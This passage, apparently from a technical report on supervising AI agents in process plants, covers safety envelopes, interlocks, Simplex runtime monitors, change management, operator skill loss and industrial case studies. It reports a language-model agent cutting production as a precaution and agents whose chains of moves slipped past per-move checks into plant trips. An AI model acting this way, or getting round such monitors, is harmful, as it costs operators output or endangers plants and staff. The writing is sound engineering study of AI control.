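The rate limits depend on how quickly the process responds and how often people look at it. The temperature loop takes nearly seven minutes to settle, so the agent might wait ten minutes between moves. At half a degree per move, it could cross the range in little more than an hour. The hourly limit extends this to more than three hours, so an operator who checks the trend every hour will notice the change before it reaches the end of the range. Rate limits can also do harm. A column close to flooding may need a feed cut much faster than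 5 percent an hour, so engineers should allow larger moves in the safe direction or leave such cuts to the conventional controls.

The vapour row is needed because settings that are each safe alone can be dangerous in combination. The vapour leaving the top condenses into reflux and product, normally 60 and 40 kmol an hour. Suppose the column floods at 109 kmol an hour. Raising reflux to 110 percent of normal brings the total to 106, and raising feed to 110 percent brings it to 104. Doing both brings it to 110, so the column floods even though every setting is within its own range. *OperAItor*, the simulated plant with a reactor and a distillation column, has similar ranges for its set points, but according to the paper they do not guarantee that the process will run safely.

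A full-size envelope is much longer. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that chose settings for the chillers, pumps and cooling towers at two sites. It had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on what the sensors would read afterwards. Software can guarantee limits on actions, because it can check a command before sending it. Limits on readings depend on a forecast. The agent used several neural networks to make that forecast and discarded any action for which

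average forecast + α × spread of the forecasts > limit

where α sets the caution and was 1 in these trials. If the water must stay below 45 °F, an average forecast of 44.5 passes with a spread of 0.3 and fails with a spread of 0.8.

The conventional controller took back control if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Staff could also switch the agent off, and a person then had to turn a switch before it could resume. Joo and Kim's software checks for recent changes by a person before it writes a value. Most envelopes should include this check because it helps to stop an agent from undoing an operator's correction.

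Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but had never had to write down every rule behind that judgement. Some of the rules they wrote conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action. Before the agent starts, a plant could find many such errors by checking the draft envelope against a year of records. If the envelope forbids something that good operators did every week, either the limit is wrong or the operators know about an exception that nobody recorded.

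### Clipping, interlocks and the safety system

The simplest enforcement is clipping, which replaces a value outside the range with the nearest permitted one:

value written = min(max(value requested, lower limit), upper limit)

If the agent requests 93.5 °C for the tray, the software writes the limit of 92 °C and refers the remaining 1.5 °C to the operator. The agent needs to receive the value actually in force, as it does after a handover. The software should also count how often it clips requests. If an agent requests values beyond the same limit all week, its goal or model is wrong, or the limit needs to be reviewed.

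Clipping works well for a controller that produces a new number every few minutes. It is riskier for a plan with several parts, because clipping one change but not another, such as the feed but not the reflux, creates a plan nobody proposed. Rejecting the whole plan and stating the reason is better, as the software in *OperAItor* does with set points outside their ranges.

Whoever runs the agent should not be the only one to check its output. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes two checks in Google's data centres. Software in the cloud checks each action against limits that the operators wrote, and the local control system then checks it against its own limits.

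In *OperAItor*, the agent may request a column pressure between 0.90 and 1.12 bar. At 1.35 bar, an interlock stops the feed and the steam and fully opens the cooling water, whatever the agent or the ordinary controllers command. The agent cannot change that threshold or bypass the interlock. In a real plant, the most important interlocks belong in the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves and must complete its response within the process safety time. Engineers should give the agent no network path for writing to that system. Even a correct interlock command may fail at the valve. In one *OperAItor* fault, a hydrogen vent can open only a fifth of the way when an interlock orders it fully open.

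*OperAItor* also suggests that plain code checks a small language model's proposals better than the model itself does. Without an agent, 18 of its 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. The smallest of the four models tested reduced this to 13 when only the format and range of its proposals were checked. Adding fixed rules about evidence, authority and operating mode reduced it to 7. When the model reviewed its own proposals instead, the plant stopped in 15 scenarios. The simulation paused the plant while the models worked, so real results would probably be worse.

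Stronger models depend less on such checks. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy*, Claude Sonnet-5 at its higher reasoning setting avoided a trip in all 39 runs, and did so again with all the checks removed. But 39 runs without a failure are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 7 percent, which is far too high to justify removing the checks from a plant.

### Switching to a simpler controller

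An interlock usually stops equipment, which is expensive. The Simplex architecture adds a milder layer that acts earlier. It pairs a complex controller, such as a learning agent, with a simple one that engineers can verify, and a monitor selects which of them runs the plant. Sha (2008) describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The monitor lets the agent's command through if the simple controller could still return the plant to a safe state afterwards, so nobody has to prove that the command is good.

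Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex, while its backup uses control laws that had been used on the older 747 for over 25 years. The aircraft should therefore stay within the region where the backup could keep it stable.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this region precisely. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety limit. The recoverable states, R, are a smaller set within the admissible ones. If the simple controller takes over anywhere in R, every later state also lies in R. The switching condition is then:

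switch if the agent's action could take the plant outside R before the next check

A common method is to shrink R by the furthest the plant can move between checks, and to switch when the state leaves the smaller region. For pressure in the methanol column, this becomes

switch if p + r × (Δt + T) + ε ≥ p_max

where p is the measured pressure, r the fastest possible rise, Δt the time to the next check, T the time the simple controller needs to stop the rise, and ε the largest sensor error. Suppose the trip limit is 1.50 bar, r is 0.02 bar a minute, T is five minutes and ε is 0.02 bar. If the monitor checks every five minutes, it has to switch at 1.28 bar. If it checks every ten seconds, it can wait until about 1.38. With a normal pressure of 1.10 bar, faster checking gives the agent over half as much room again, at no cost in safety.

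Whether a state is recoverable depends on more than pressure. At 1.45 bar the column may be safe if the simple controller cut the steam four minutes ago, but may be unrecoverable if the steam valve is still open. R therefore needs a dimension for each quantity that affects recovery, and calculating it is the hard part. Overestimating R is dangerous, while underestimating it takes control from the agent when nothing is wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the description of R limits how good the switching logic can be.

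The simple controller for the column could be the existing PID loops with conservative set points and a fixed rule for cutting the steam. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that it always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers assumed. Running it on the agent's server would break the first condition. The monitor should not return control to the agent as soon as the pressure falls to 1.27 bar, because the two controllers may then alternate every few minutes. The operator can decide when the agent resumes.

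The cooling system that Luo and colleagues describe resembles Simplex, but it returned control only after the agent had broken a limit. Waiting that long is acceptable when water is slightly too warm, but a column close to flooding needs the switch to happen before it reaches the limit.

A person can also replace the complex controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives a human pilot as one possibility, and Sha gives a patient who controls a morphine pump. In a plant, the same monitor could check an operator's override, so that a mistaken override would not have to end in a trip.

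### Changing the knowledge

Process plants alter equipment through a procedure called management of change. The proposer writes down what will change and why, people with other expertise look for hazards, and a named person authorises the change before anybody makes it. New limits, weights, retrained networks and edited prompts belong in this procedure, because an error in any of them repeats until somebody finds it.

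Retraining is hard to fit into the procedure. Luo and colleagues retrained their agent every day on all the data up to that day, and no plant can hold a hazard review every day. People can instead review the retraining process, meaning the data, the reward and the tests a new network must pass. Software can then release the networks that pass and send the others to an engineer.

The tests have to cover more than accuracy. Early networks in the cooling project predicted energy use well while ignoring the agent's actions, because the conventional controller had hardly ever varied its settings in the recorded data. Such a network is useless for choosing an action. The engineers wrote down a few dozen relationships that any good network should reproduce, such as the extra energy used by running two chillers when one is enough. The average error on these tests became the main factor in deciding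 whether to release a new network. For the column, a test could check that more steam raises the predicted tray temperature.

A repair can also make the agent's knowledge wrong. At one point, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe. The agent learned to set that chiller to 47 °F to get water at the 45 °F limit. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's thermometer to match the pipe, the same setting would produce water 2 °F too warm until the agent learned the new relationship. Sensor calibration therefore belongs on the list of changes that require checking the agent, even though it doesn't change the agent's software.

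Before a new network controls anything, engineers can run it beside the old one and compare their outputs. When the new network does take control, a simple backup should be ready. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), designers first proposed the Simplex architecture, which provides such a backup, for testing new controllers and updating control software while the system was running.

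### Where limits fall short

The envelope covers only the hazards its writers thought of. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy*, 3 of 156 runs with a language model in charge ended in a trip, each after a chain of moves that had passed the checks. In one of these runs, the plant would have recovered from a feed disturbance without help, but GLM-5.2 made five moves in less than six hours. These set the liquid levels downstream swinging, and about seven hours later a vessel drained to its trip level. The checking software had simulated each move separately, and only six hours ahead. The paper recommends checking whole sequences of moves and comparing the plant's behaviour with the forecasts made for earlier moves. If the two diverge, control should pass to a fixed safe procedure or a person. The comparison can catch a hazard nobody anticipated, provided it affects something the plant measures.

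Broken equipment can also invalidate the switching condition. If the condenser loses most of its cooling, cutting the steam may no longer stop the pressure rising within five minutes, and switching at 1.28 bar is then too late. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha propose a version for software and physical failures that occur together. However, no controller can keep the plant running in every case. In four *OperAItor* scenarios with lost condenser cooling, none of the single actions tested would have done so, and the interlock had to stop the plant.

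A faulty sensor, such as the tray thermometer that read 5 °C too low, can give the agent, the envelope and the monitor the same wrong reading. Adding an identical thermometer helps little if both fail in the same way. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different types of sensor, so that the safeguards share fewer faults. The interlocks in *OperAItor* are unaffected when a pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, but only because the simulation gives them the true pressure. A real interlock has to rely on another sensor, and at Buncefield the level gauge and the independent switch both failed. People therefore have to keep testing the independent sensors. A list like Joo and Kim's would show which safeguards depend on the same assumption.

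An agent can also respect every limit and still pursue the wrong goal. Over its 39 runs without a trip, Claude Sonnet-5 made 11 percent less product than the full conventional control system, partly because it cut production as a precaution. No limit would detect this loss, but a comparison with the conventional system would. Luo and colleagues made this kind of comparison by letting an agent and a conventional controller run the cooling on alternate days. The comparison can still mislead if it uses only the quantities in the reward and the reward omits something, such as valve wear, so engineers should also track some quantities outside the reward.

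Finally, limits tend to widen over time. Gamble and Gao describe deliberately narrow limits that Google planned to widen as the technology matured. Luo and colleagues relaxed limits several times after finding that the conventional controller was allowed to do things the agent was not. Those decisions were reasonable, but the pressure is mostly to loosen limits, because a tight one costs money every day and draws complaints, while a loose one does no harm until the limit is needed. Seven successive extensions of 10 percent nearly double a range without anyone approving an increase of that size.

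Each request to widen a limit should therefore show the original value and every extension since, and a new limit should expire unless someone renews it with evidence from operation. People who are not responsible for the agent's savings should control the trip limits. Operators should still be able to tighten the agent's envelope, but loosening it beyond the approved values should require the full review.

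## When automation fails: laboratory and control-room evidence

Envelopes and interlocks reduce how often a person has to rescue a process, but some rescues are still needed. If the agent's server crashes, or the agent starts choosing bad settings for a reason nobody foresaw, an operator has to run the methanol column by hand after months of watching. Operators keep choosing feed rates when the agent only diagnoses faults, but they lose that practice when it also plans and executes. Researchers have argued for over forty years about how much this loss weakens an operator's ability to take over, and they still disagree about whether the laboratory results hold in a real control room.

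### What the operator loses

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process control, argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Those remaining tasks usually include handling abnormal situations, which is the hardest part of the job.

Bainbridge thought that operators who only watch lose some of their manual skill. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth moves, while beginners make it swing around the target. Without practice, people lose their sense of how far to move a valve and when. By the stability limit derived earlier, the column's liquid level settles only if correction strength multiplied by total delay stays below about 1.57. Suppose the delay is three minutes and a practised operator corrects with a strength of 0.2 per minute, which gives 0.6. An out-of-practice operator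 whose corrections are three times as large reaches 1.8, so each swing is bigger than the last. That operator will also find it hard to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections.

Operators' knowledge of the process also fades when they rarely use it. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

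Operators also lose track of the current situation. Someone running a column by hand remembers conclusions and expectations more than raw readings, for example that the reboiler has responded slowly since the morning. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from a failed agent gets no such preparation. In the steam-pipe case described earlier, the total time available was under seven minutes.

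Good control can also hide a developing fault. If deposits build up in the reboiler, the agent opens the steam valve a little further each week and the tray stays at 90 °C. The operator may notice nothing until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor the variables they control for unusual movements. For the column, plotting the steam used per tonne of feed would reveal the deposits weeks earlier.

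*Ironies of Automation* reviews existing studies and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence favours automation. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator.

### A navigation task

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and varied how much control people kept. When the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide. The delays were associated with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening and what would happen next.

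In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who kept more control lost less awareness, and intermediate levels of automation seemed to work best. Workload did not differ reliably between levels, so overload alone did not explain the loss. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. An operator who chooses a feed rate has to compare options and predict their effects, while one who watches the agent choose can skip both steps.

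This is the out-of-the-loop problem, the loss of awareness and skill in people who watch a process they no longer control. The experiment is good evidence for the loss of awareness, but it provides little evidence about skill because skill fades over months.

### Eighteen experiments together

Individual experiments gave conflicting results, so Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 of them, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked one system as more automated than another if it had more authority at the same stage, covered a later stage, or both. Manual work ranked lowest. No experiment compared high authority at an early stage with low authority at a later one, so the researchers never had to decide which was more automated.

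They then ranked the results within each experiment, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. A tau of +1 means the outcome rises with every step in automation, −1 means it falls with every step, and 0 means there is no consistent relation. The table gives the average tau for each outcome. The p-value is the probability of getting an average at least this far in the predicted direction if automation had no effect.

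| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p | Individual results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Under 0.001 | 12 better, 3 no relation, 1 worse |
| Main task after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 | 5 worse, 3 little or no relation, 1 better |
| Side task while automation works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 | 3 better, 5 no relation |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 | 6 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |
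| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 | 5 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |

More automation helps while it works but makes things worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In the pooled results, each further step in automation seemed to add some risk, which doesn't support the earlier hope that a medium degree of automation would give most of the benefit without making failures worse.

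The benefit of automation in normal operation is much better established than the harm after a breakdown. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are defensible when the prediction was made beforehand, but two-sided tests would double the p-values to about 0.06 for breakdowns and 0.10 for awareness. Some experiments also counted following wrong advice as evidence of low awareness. People may follow wrong advice for other reasons, so the awareness figure partly reflects how they performed.

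Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If only the most automated of three systems differs from the others, tau is 0.82 whether the difference is one second or ten minutes. A plant's choice of design depends on that size. Suppose an agent that writes its own settings earns $200,000 a year more than one that only advises, and fails once every two years. If the more automated design raises the chance of a botched rescue from 5 to 15 percent, it causes one extra botched rescue every 20 years, so it is more profitable only if a botched rescue costs less than $4 million. With a rise from 5 to 7 percent, the break-even cost would be $20 million. Tau could be the same in both cases, so the meta-analysis can't be used to tell them apart.

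### Does the cost jump between analysis and planning?

Onnasch and colleagues' most useful conclusion for designers is that people cope much worse with a breakdown once the machine takes over some or all of the choice of action. They looked separately at six experiments that compared support for analysing information with support for choosing actions. The average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in these six, far stronger than the −0.34 for all nine. In MAPE-K terms, an agent could diagnose the fouled reboiler without much reducing the operator's readiness, but choosing the new feed rate would reduce it more.

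The mechanism is plausible, since people remember things better when they produce them themselves, and it fits what Endsley and Kiris suspected. But the −0.90 is the average of only two results, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from Manzey's group in Berlin.

One of the two is the life-support experiment described earlier, where the people who had trouble returning to manual work had used the aid that also carried out the actions. On that evidence, the boundary could just as well lie between plan and execute. A designer can reasonably take extra care when automation moves from diagnosis to choice, but experiments have not established that the threshold lies there.

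### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Most of the people in these experiments were students. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and one of those four gave military personnel work outside their expertise. Among the nine experiments with a breakdown, only Metzger and Parasuraman's tested professionals doing their own kind of work, and its 20 air traffic controllers showed no significant effect.

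Jamieson and Skraaning had better access to professionals through a research laboratory at Halden in Norway, whose full-scope simulators reproduce a nuclear plant's control room. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four nuclear simulator studies from 1998 to 2009.

In the 2009 study, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 percent reactor power while operators dealt with failures. The researchers searched the records for moments when a crew had lost track of the plant. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the crew was in the loop, and had experts review the 17. They concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. They looked only at high automation, so the study can't show whether the same crews would have done better with less.

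The 1998 study raised doubts about the concept of levels of automation. Experts had classified six realistic scenarios by level, but when Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce this from records of controllers, interlocks and manual actions, they could justify almost any classification by changing what they counted. It is equally not obvious whether a column with an advisory agent and every loop in automatic is more or less automated than one whose agent writes the feed rate while the operator controls the steam by hand. Several airlines dropped policies based on fixed levels because pilots can combine autopilot functions in many ways.

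The other two studies, both from 2002, compared versions of software that guides operators through written procedures. In a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but the degree of automation had no significant effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. The test was weak because its statistics are consistent with only six participants, who worked alone and did not have to use the software. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants as mostly engineers on one slide and as licensed operators on another.

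The main evidence is the Halden experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) use to challenge the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed crews of three each worked through four scenarios, one with manual procedures and three with increasing automation. Each scenario began with a roughly half-hour test of the plant's pressure relief system. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. A disturbance followed, and then an automatic reactor shutdown. Both events made the relief system act again, so the faulty valve let coolant escape unless the crew closed the block valve quickly.

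The degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with more automation. This effect was large, accounting for about 30 percent of the variation in the scores. But the crews also reported poorer cooperation with the software and more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation.

### Whether it was a proper test

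Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important is that the failure was in a valve, and the automated procedure software kept working. Working software may well help a crew manage a broken valve, and more automation may help more. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when a crew loses the software or receives wrong instructions from it.

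Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the stuck valve did stop the automation, because the conditions for the next step in the procedure were no longer met. Skraaning and Jamieson develop the point in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which uses three aviation events to argue for a wider definition of failure. This definition includes automation that works as its designers intended but still misleads people, for instance because a sensor is wrong. It suits industrial plants, where a faulty thermometer is more likely than an agent that stops working entirely.

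But even under the wider definition, the experiment is not a sound test of the original prediction. A procedure that halts at a faulty valve gives the crew a clue that something is wrong, whereas an agent that acts on a faulty thermometer reading carries on with the wrong plan. Jamieson and Skraaning have also classified the result inconsistently, as routine performance in their 2018 table and as performance during a failure in their 2020 article. Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment had no separate measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during a failure.

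They are also right to question the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of various process measurements, and the researchers compared these with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that pausing a realistic simulation to ask questions would disturb the crew, and that no measure of awareness is well validated for process control. That is a fair defence of their choice of measure, but it also weakens their claim that awareness improved.

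The argument about sample size is more evenly balanced. Suppose the delay caused by automation varies between crews with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. A simple comparison of two conditions across eight crews would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average delay of about 70 seconds, but would usually miss one of 30. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), their reply to the five objections, Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series. This raised the statistical power to 0.94, but they still found no significant effect (p = 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance). The result makes a large effect in that setting unlikely but doesn't exclude a small one, because power is calculated for an effect of an assumed size.

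Wickens and colleagues also wanted the crews' ratings to carry more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning think the complaints may reflect unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation. Either could be true, but experienced operators may notice that they are close to losing track of what is happening before their performance shows it, and a plant would be unwise to ignore such a warning from its staff.

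Small samples are a problem for evidence on both sides. Two of the other experiments with non-students that Jamieson and Skraaning cite had six participants in all and three per condition, so their null results are weak evidence. After the exchange, the lumberjack effect remains reasonably well supported for students who lose an aid in a simple task. A large penalty looks unlikely for licensed crews whose automation keeps running while equipment breaks, but the nuclear experiments don't settle whether there would be one for crews whose agent gives bad instructions or disappears.

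### Newer evidence and learning agents

Other nuclear experiments have supported the laboratory pattern on awareness. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures. With high automation, operators performed well and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness fell. The Halden crews' awareness rose in a similar comparison, and different measures may partly explain the conflicting results.

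Experiments at the US nuclear regulator's test facility are relevant to the complaint about students. *Novices as models of expert operators* summarises these experiments, in which students and expert operators used simulated control-room screens. The method was meant to place comparable mental demands on both groups, and it did, so students can stand in for operators when researchers look for workload problems. The researchers planned to extend the method to automation but had not yet done so. The results therefore don't show that students would recover from a failed agent as well as operators, whose years of experience should help most in that situation.

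Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI tools often automate decisions their designers meant only to support. When software replaces a person's analysis, the person may become a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. If so, the loss starts at the analyse stage, one step earlier than Onnasch and colleagues suggest. The argument about analysis is theoretical, but one analysis of the formaldehyde-plant experiments offers some support, because it found lower awareness scores even though the AI only advised and people chose every action.

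Those experiments are also the closest to a control room with a learning agent. But they did not cover how people who have worked with such an agent for months cope when it stops or goes wrong, which the people running a plant would need to know.

### Rare failures and fading skills

An experiment can surprise a crew with a failed agent only once, because afterwards people expect another failure and watch more closely. The Halden crews met a stuck relief valve in all four scenarios, so it stopped being a surprise, and the opening test gave them a chance to notice it before it mattered. The task was still not trivial, since crews varied widely in whether and when they closed the block valve.

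Testing how crews respond to true surprises would take far more crews than the eight in the Halden experiment. Suppose crews rescue the process 80 percent of the time with one design and 60 percent with another. If each crew faced only one surprise, researchers would need about 80 crews for each design to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

A bigger gap is how briefly participants had used the automation. The student experiments gave people little time to acquire a skill, let alone lose one. The Halden crews were licensed and new to the software, so it had not had time to erode their skills. Bainbridge would expect people who learned the job before the automation arrived to perform well, as these crews did. Their performance is little evidence that an operator hired after the agent, who may never have run the column by hand for a whole shift, would do the same.

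Operators won't get enough practice at manual control from ordinary operation. If an agent fails once every two years and five crews share the shifts, each crew meets a failure about once in ten years. Half an hour of manual control every month would give each crew 120 sessions over the same period. The plants with the most reliable automation may therefore need to spend the most on training. Bainbridge suggested a short spell of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is unrealistic. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, but training fast reactions requires an accurate one. Operators can't rehearse faults that nobody has imagined, so they should also practise general strategies for unfamiliar problems.

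A plant can also measure the loss itself. Every few months, trainers could withdraw the agent without warning during a simulator session and record how long each crew takes to return the column to steady operation. They should vary the failure, so that the agent sometimes stops and sometimes keeps issuing plausible but wrong settings. Results from before the agent was introduced would give a baseline. If recovery times lengthen over the following years, the plant can add manual practice or give some of the planning back to its operators.

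## Plants that moved from advice to direct control

The people in those experiments were new to their automation. At a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators have worked with a learning agent for more than four years. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The agent first gave advice and now moves two valves directly. Google's data centres and a Saudi gas plant have also given learning agents direct control. The figures for all three come from the companies involved.

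### Two valves on a butadiene column

Butadiene is a raw material for synthetic rubber, and the plant distils it from other substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators had to keep the liquid level in the column steady while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Rain or snow could suddenly change the air temperature and disrupt this balance. Neither PID loops nor more advanced controllers had managed to maintain it, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes the project, based on a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. The article is sponsored coverage of a 2026 user conference held by Yokogawa, which supplied the agent.

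Sakura's team left alone the loops that already worked and chose one that needed frequent manual work, had a clear objective and useful data, and would make a real difference to quality and energy use. This was a sensible choice, but it gave the agent a favourable test. The column is slow enough for a person to control with one adjustment every 15 minutes.

The agent is a reinforcement-learning controller that uses FKDPP, an algorithm developed by Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator of the plant and trained the agent on it. They then compared its actions with past operating data, including at moments when problems had occurred. With live data, they checked whether control was stable, the product met its specification, and veteran operators were satisfied with the agent's instructions. If they found its behaviour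 hard to explain or saw no clear energy benefit, they went back to training.

The agent then spent six months in advisory mode. Operators reviewed its recommended valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. At the old rate of one round every 15 minutes, they would have seen about 17,500 recommendations. The companies' accounts don't include how many the operators rejected, which would show how often experienced people disagreed with the agent just before it took over.

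On 17 January 2022 the agent began to set the valves itself. It ran until 21 February, for 35 days (840 hours). Nobody took over manually, and all the product met its specification. Fixed rules limited what the agent could do, and the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active. The companies had planned what to do if the agent malfunctioned, and operators could stop it and return to conventional operation.

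### Phone calls during the trial

A plant employee interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if it was OK to stop the AI. They were nervous because the agent was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

The calls make "no manual takeover" a less impressive result than it sounds. The trial was meant to show a long unbroken run, and the operators asked before using a power they officially had, so the 35 days reflect their restraint as well as the agent's performance. That restraint seems to have been right, since the product stayed within its limits. But in a faster process, the phone call would take up some of the time available to intervene. A plant that starts a similar trial should tell its operators to stop the agent first and call afterwards, and should not treat an interrupted run as a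 failure.

The staff say they have also learned new techniques from the agent's strange moves, by watching it operate the two valves at the same time, which they say a person cannot do. An operator who sees an unfamiliar move can't easily tell whether it is clever or wrong, but can check the liquid level, which the agent keeps within 5 percent of its target. The staff want to narrow that margin to about 2 percent.

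The agent resumed operation after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it had kept the column stable for almost a year, while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. Sakura says it has now run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems related to the model.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on which model this was. In the 2023 announcement, the company cited as a strength that the same model could stay in use after engineers had modified the plant during a shutdown. According to the later interview article, a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day run. At the time of the interviews, staff were also building another version, with the current one as a fallback. The four years are therefore good evidence of how the plant runs and revises its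 agent, but weaker evidence that one trained model can keep working for that long.

### What the 40 percent saving covers

The companies report that the agent cut steam use by 40 percent compared with manual control, but a footnote to the 2023 announcement limits this figure to the steam used to maintain the liquid level. If that were half of the column's steam, total use would fall by 20 percent, and if it were a quarter, by 10 percent. Later accounts, including Control Global's, omit the footnote and give 40 percent as the reduction in steam use.

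The saving was also measured against operators who had other work to do and moved the valves every 15 minutes. Some of it may come from more frequent adjustment, which a better conventional controller could also provide if engineers managed to design one. ENEOS had tried to do so and failed, so the comparison is fair for this plant, but it gives little evidence of what an agent would add at a plant with a well-tuned MPC system.

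### From special project to standard feature

Yokogawa now includes this kind of control in its main product, the CENTUM control system. Its Japanese press release, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), announced that AI functions would be standard from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary written by AI agents for a French news site, adds that the agent runs as a block inside the field controller, the computer that executes the ordinary loops. Operators follow it from their usual screens, as they would a PID loop.

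A familiar display makes the agent easier to watch, but it may lead operators to assume that a trained network is as easy to check as a PID loop. Running the network and the PID loops in one field controller also raises Sha's question of whether a fault in the complex software could disturb the simple loops.

The same release of CENTUM can estimate a concentration or product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and it displays how much each measurement contributed. This could help an operator notice that an estimate depends heavily on one suspect thermometer. But if the agent uses that estimate to control the column, a faulty thermometer will distort both the agent's actions and the estimate on the operator's screen.

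The feature still requires preparation. ENEOS and Yokogawa took a year and a half from the start of the project to the end of the 35-day run. A customer who skips the simulator, the engineering review or the months of advisory operation will have much less reason to trust the result.

### Google's cooling systems

In 2016 Google introduced software that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres, and operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they found that following the advice took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether the software could save as much energy without their involvement. By 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly at several sites.

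The newer system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict the energy use of different combinations of actions, and the software picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that satisfies its safety constraints. A person entering settings at that pace would do so 288 times a day, three times as often as the operators at Yokkaichi. Advisory mode is a good way to test an agent, because people see what it would do before it can do any harm. But operators asked to make decisions this often will probably end up entering the recommended settings without reviewing them, so advisory mode is a poor permanent arrangement for such decisions.

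Besides the limits and double checks described earlier, Google's design discards actions the agent is unsure about. It monitors the system continuously and automatically transfers control to a neutral state if the agent violates a safety constraint. The transfer is gradual, to avoid a sudden change in the equipment. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the local control system's rules and heuristics then take over.

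Operators have much less to do after switching off the agent at Google, where another automatic system takes over the cooling, than at ENEOS's Yokkaichi plant. There, a person has to adjust the two valves by hand because no conventional controller could do the job. The switch may be equally easy to use in both places, but at Yokkaichi this fallback works only as long as somebody on the shift still knows how to run the column.

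Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in efficiency grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. They measure the energy used per unit of cooling, so at a data centre where cooling takes a tenth of the power, a 30 percent improvement would reduce total electricity use by about 3 percent. The baseline is the sites' own past performance, so changes in weather, equipment or server load could account for part of the difference. The alternate-day comparison by Luo and colleagues is less vulnerable to such changes.

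Here too the agent surprised the people watching it, by producing colder water than usual in winter, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. A cautious engineer might have ruled this out in advance with a limit on water temperature. If operators are free to investigate odd results and engineers are willing to revise limits afterwards, a plant can benefit from such discoveries without giving the agent unlimited freedom at the start.

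### Several agents at a gas plant

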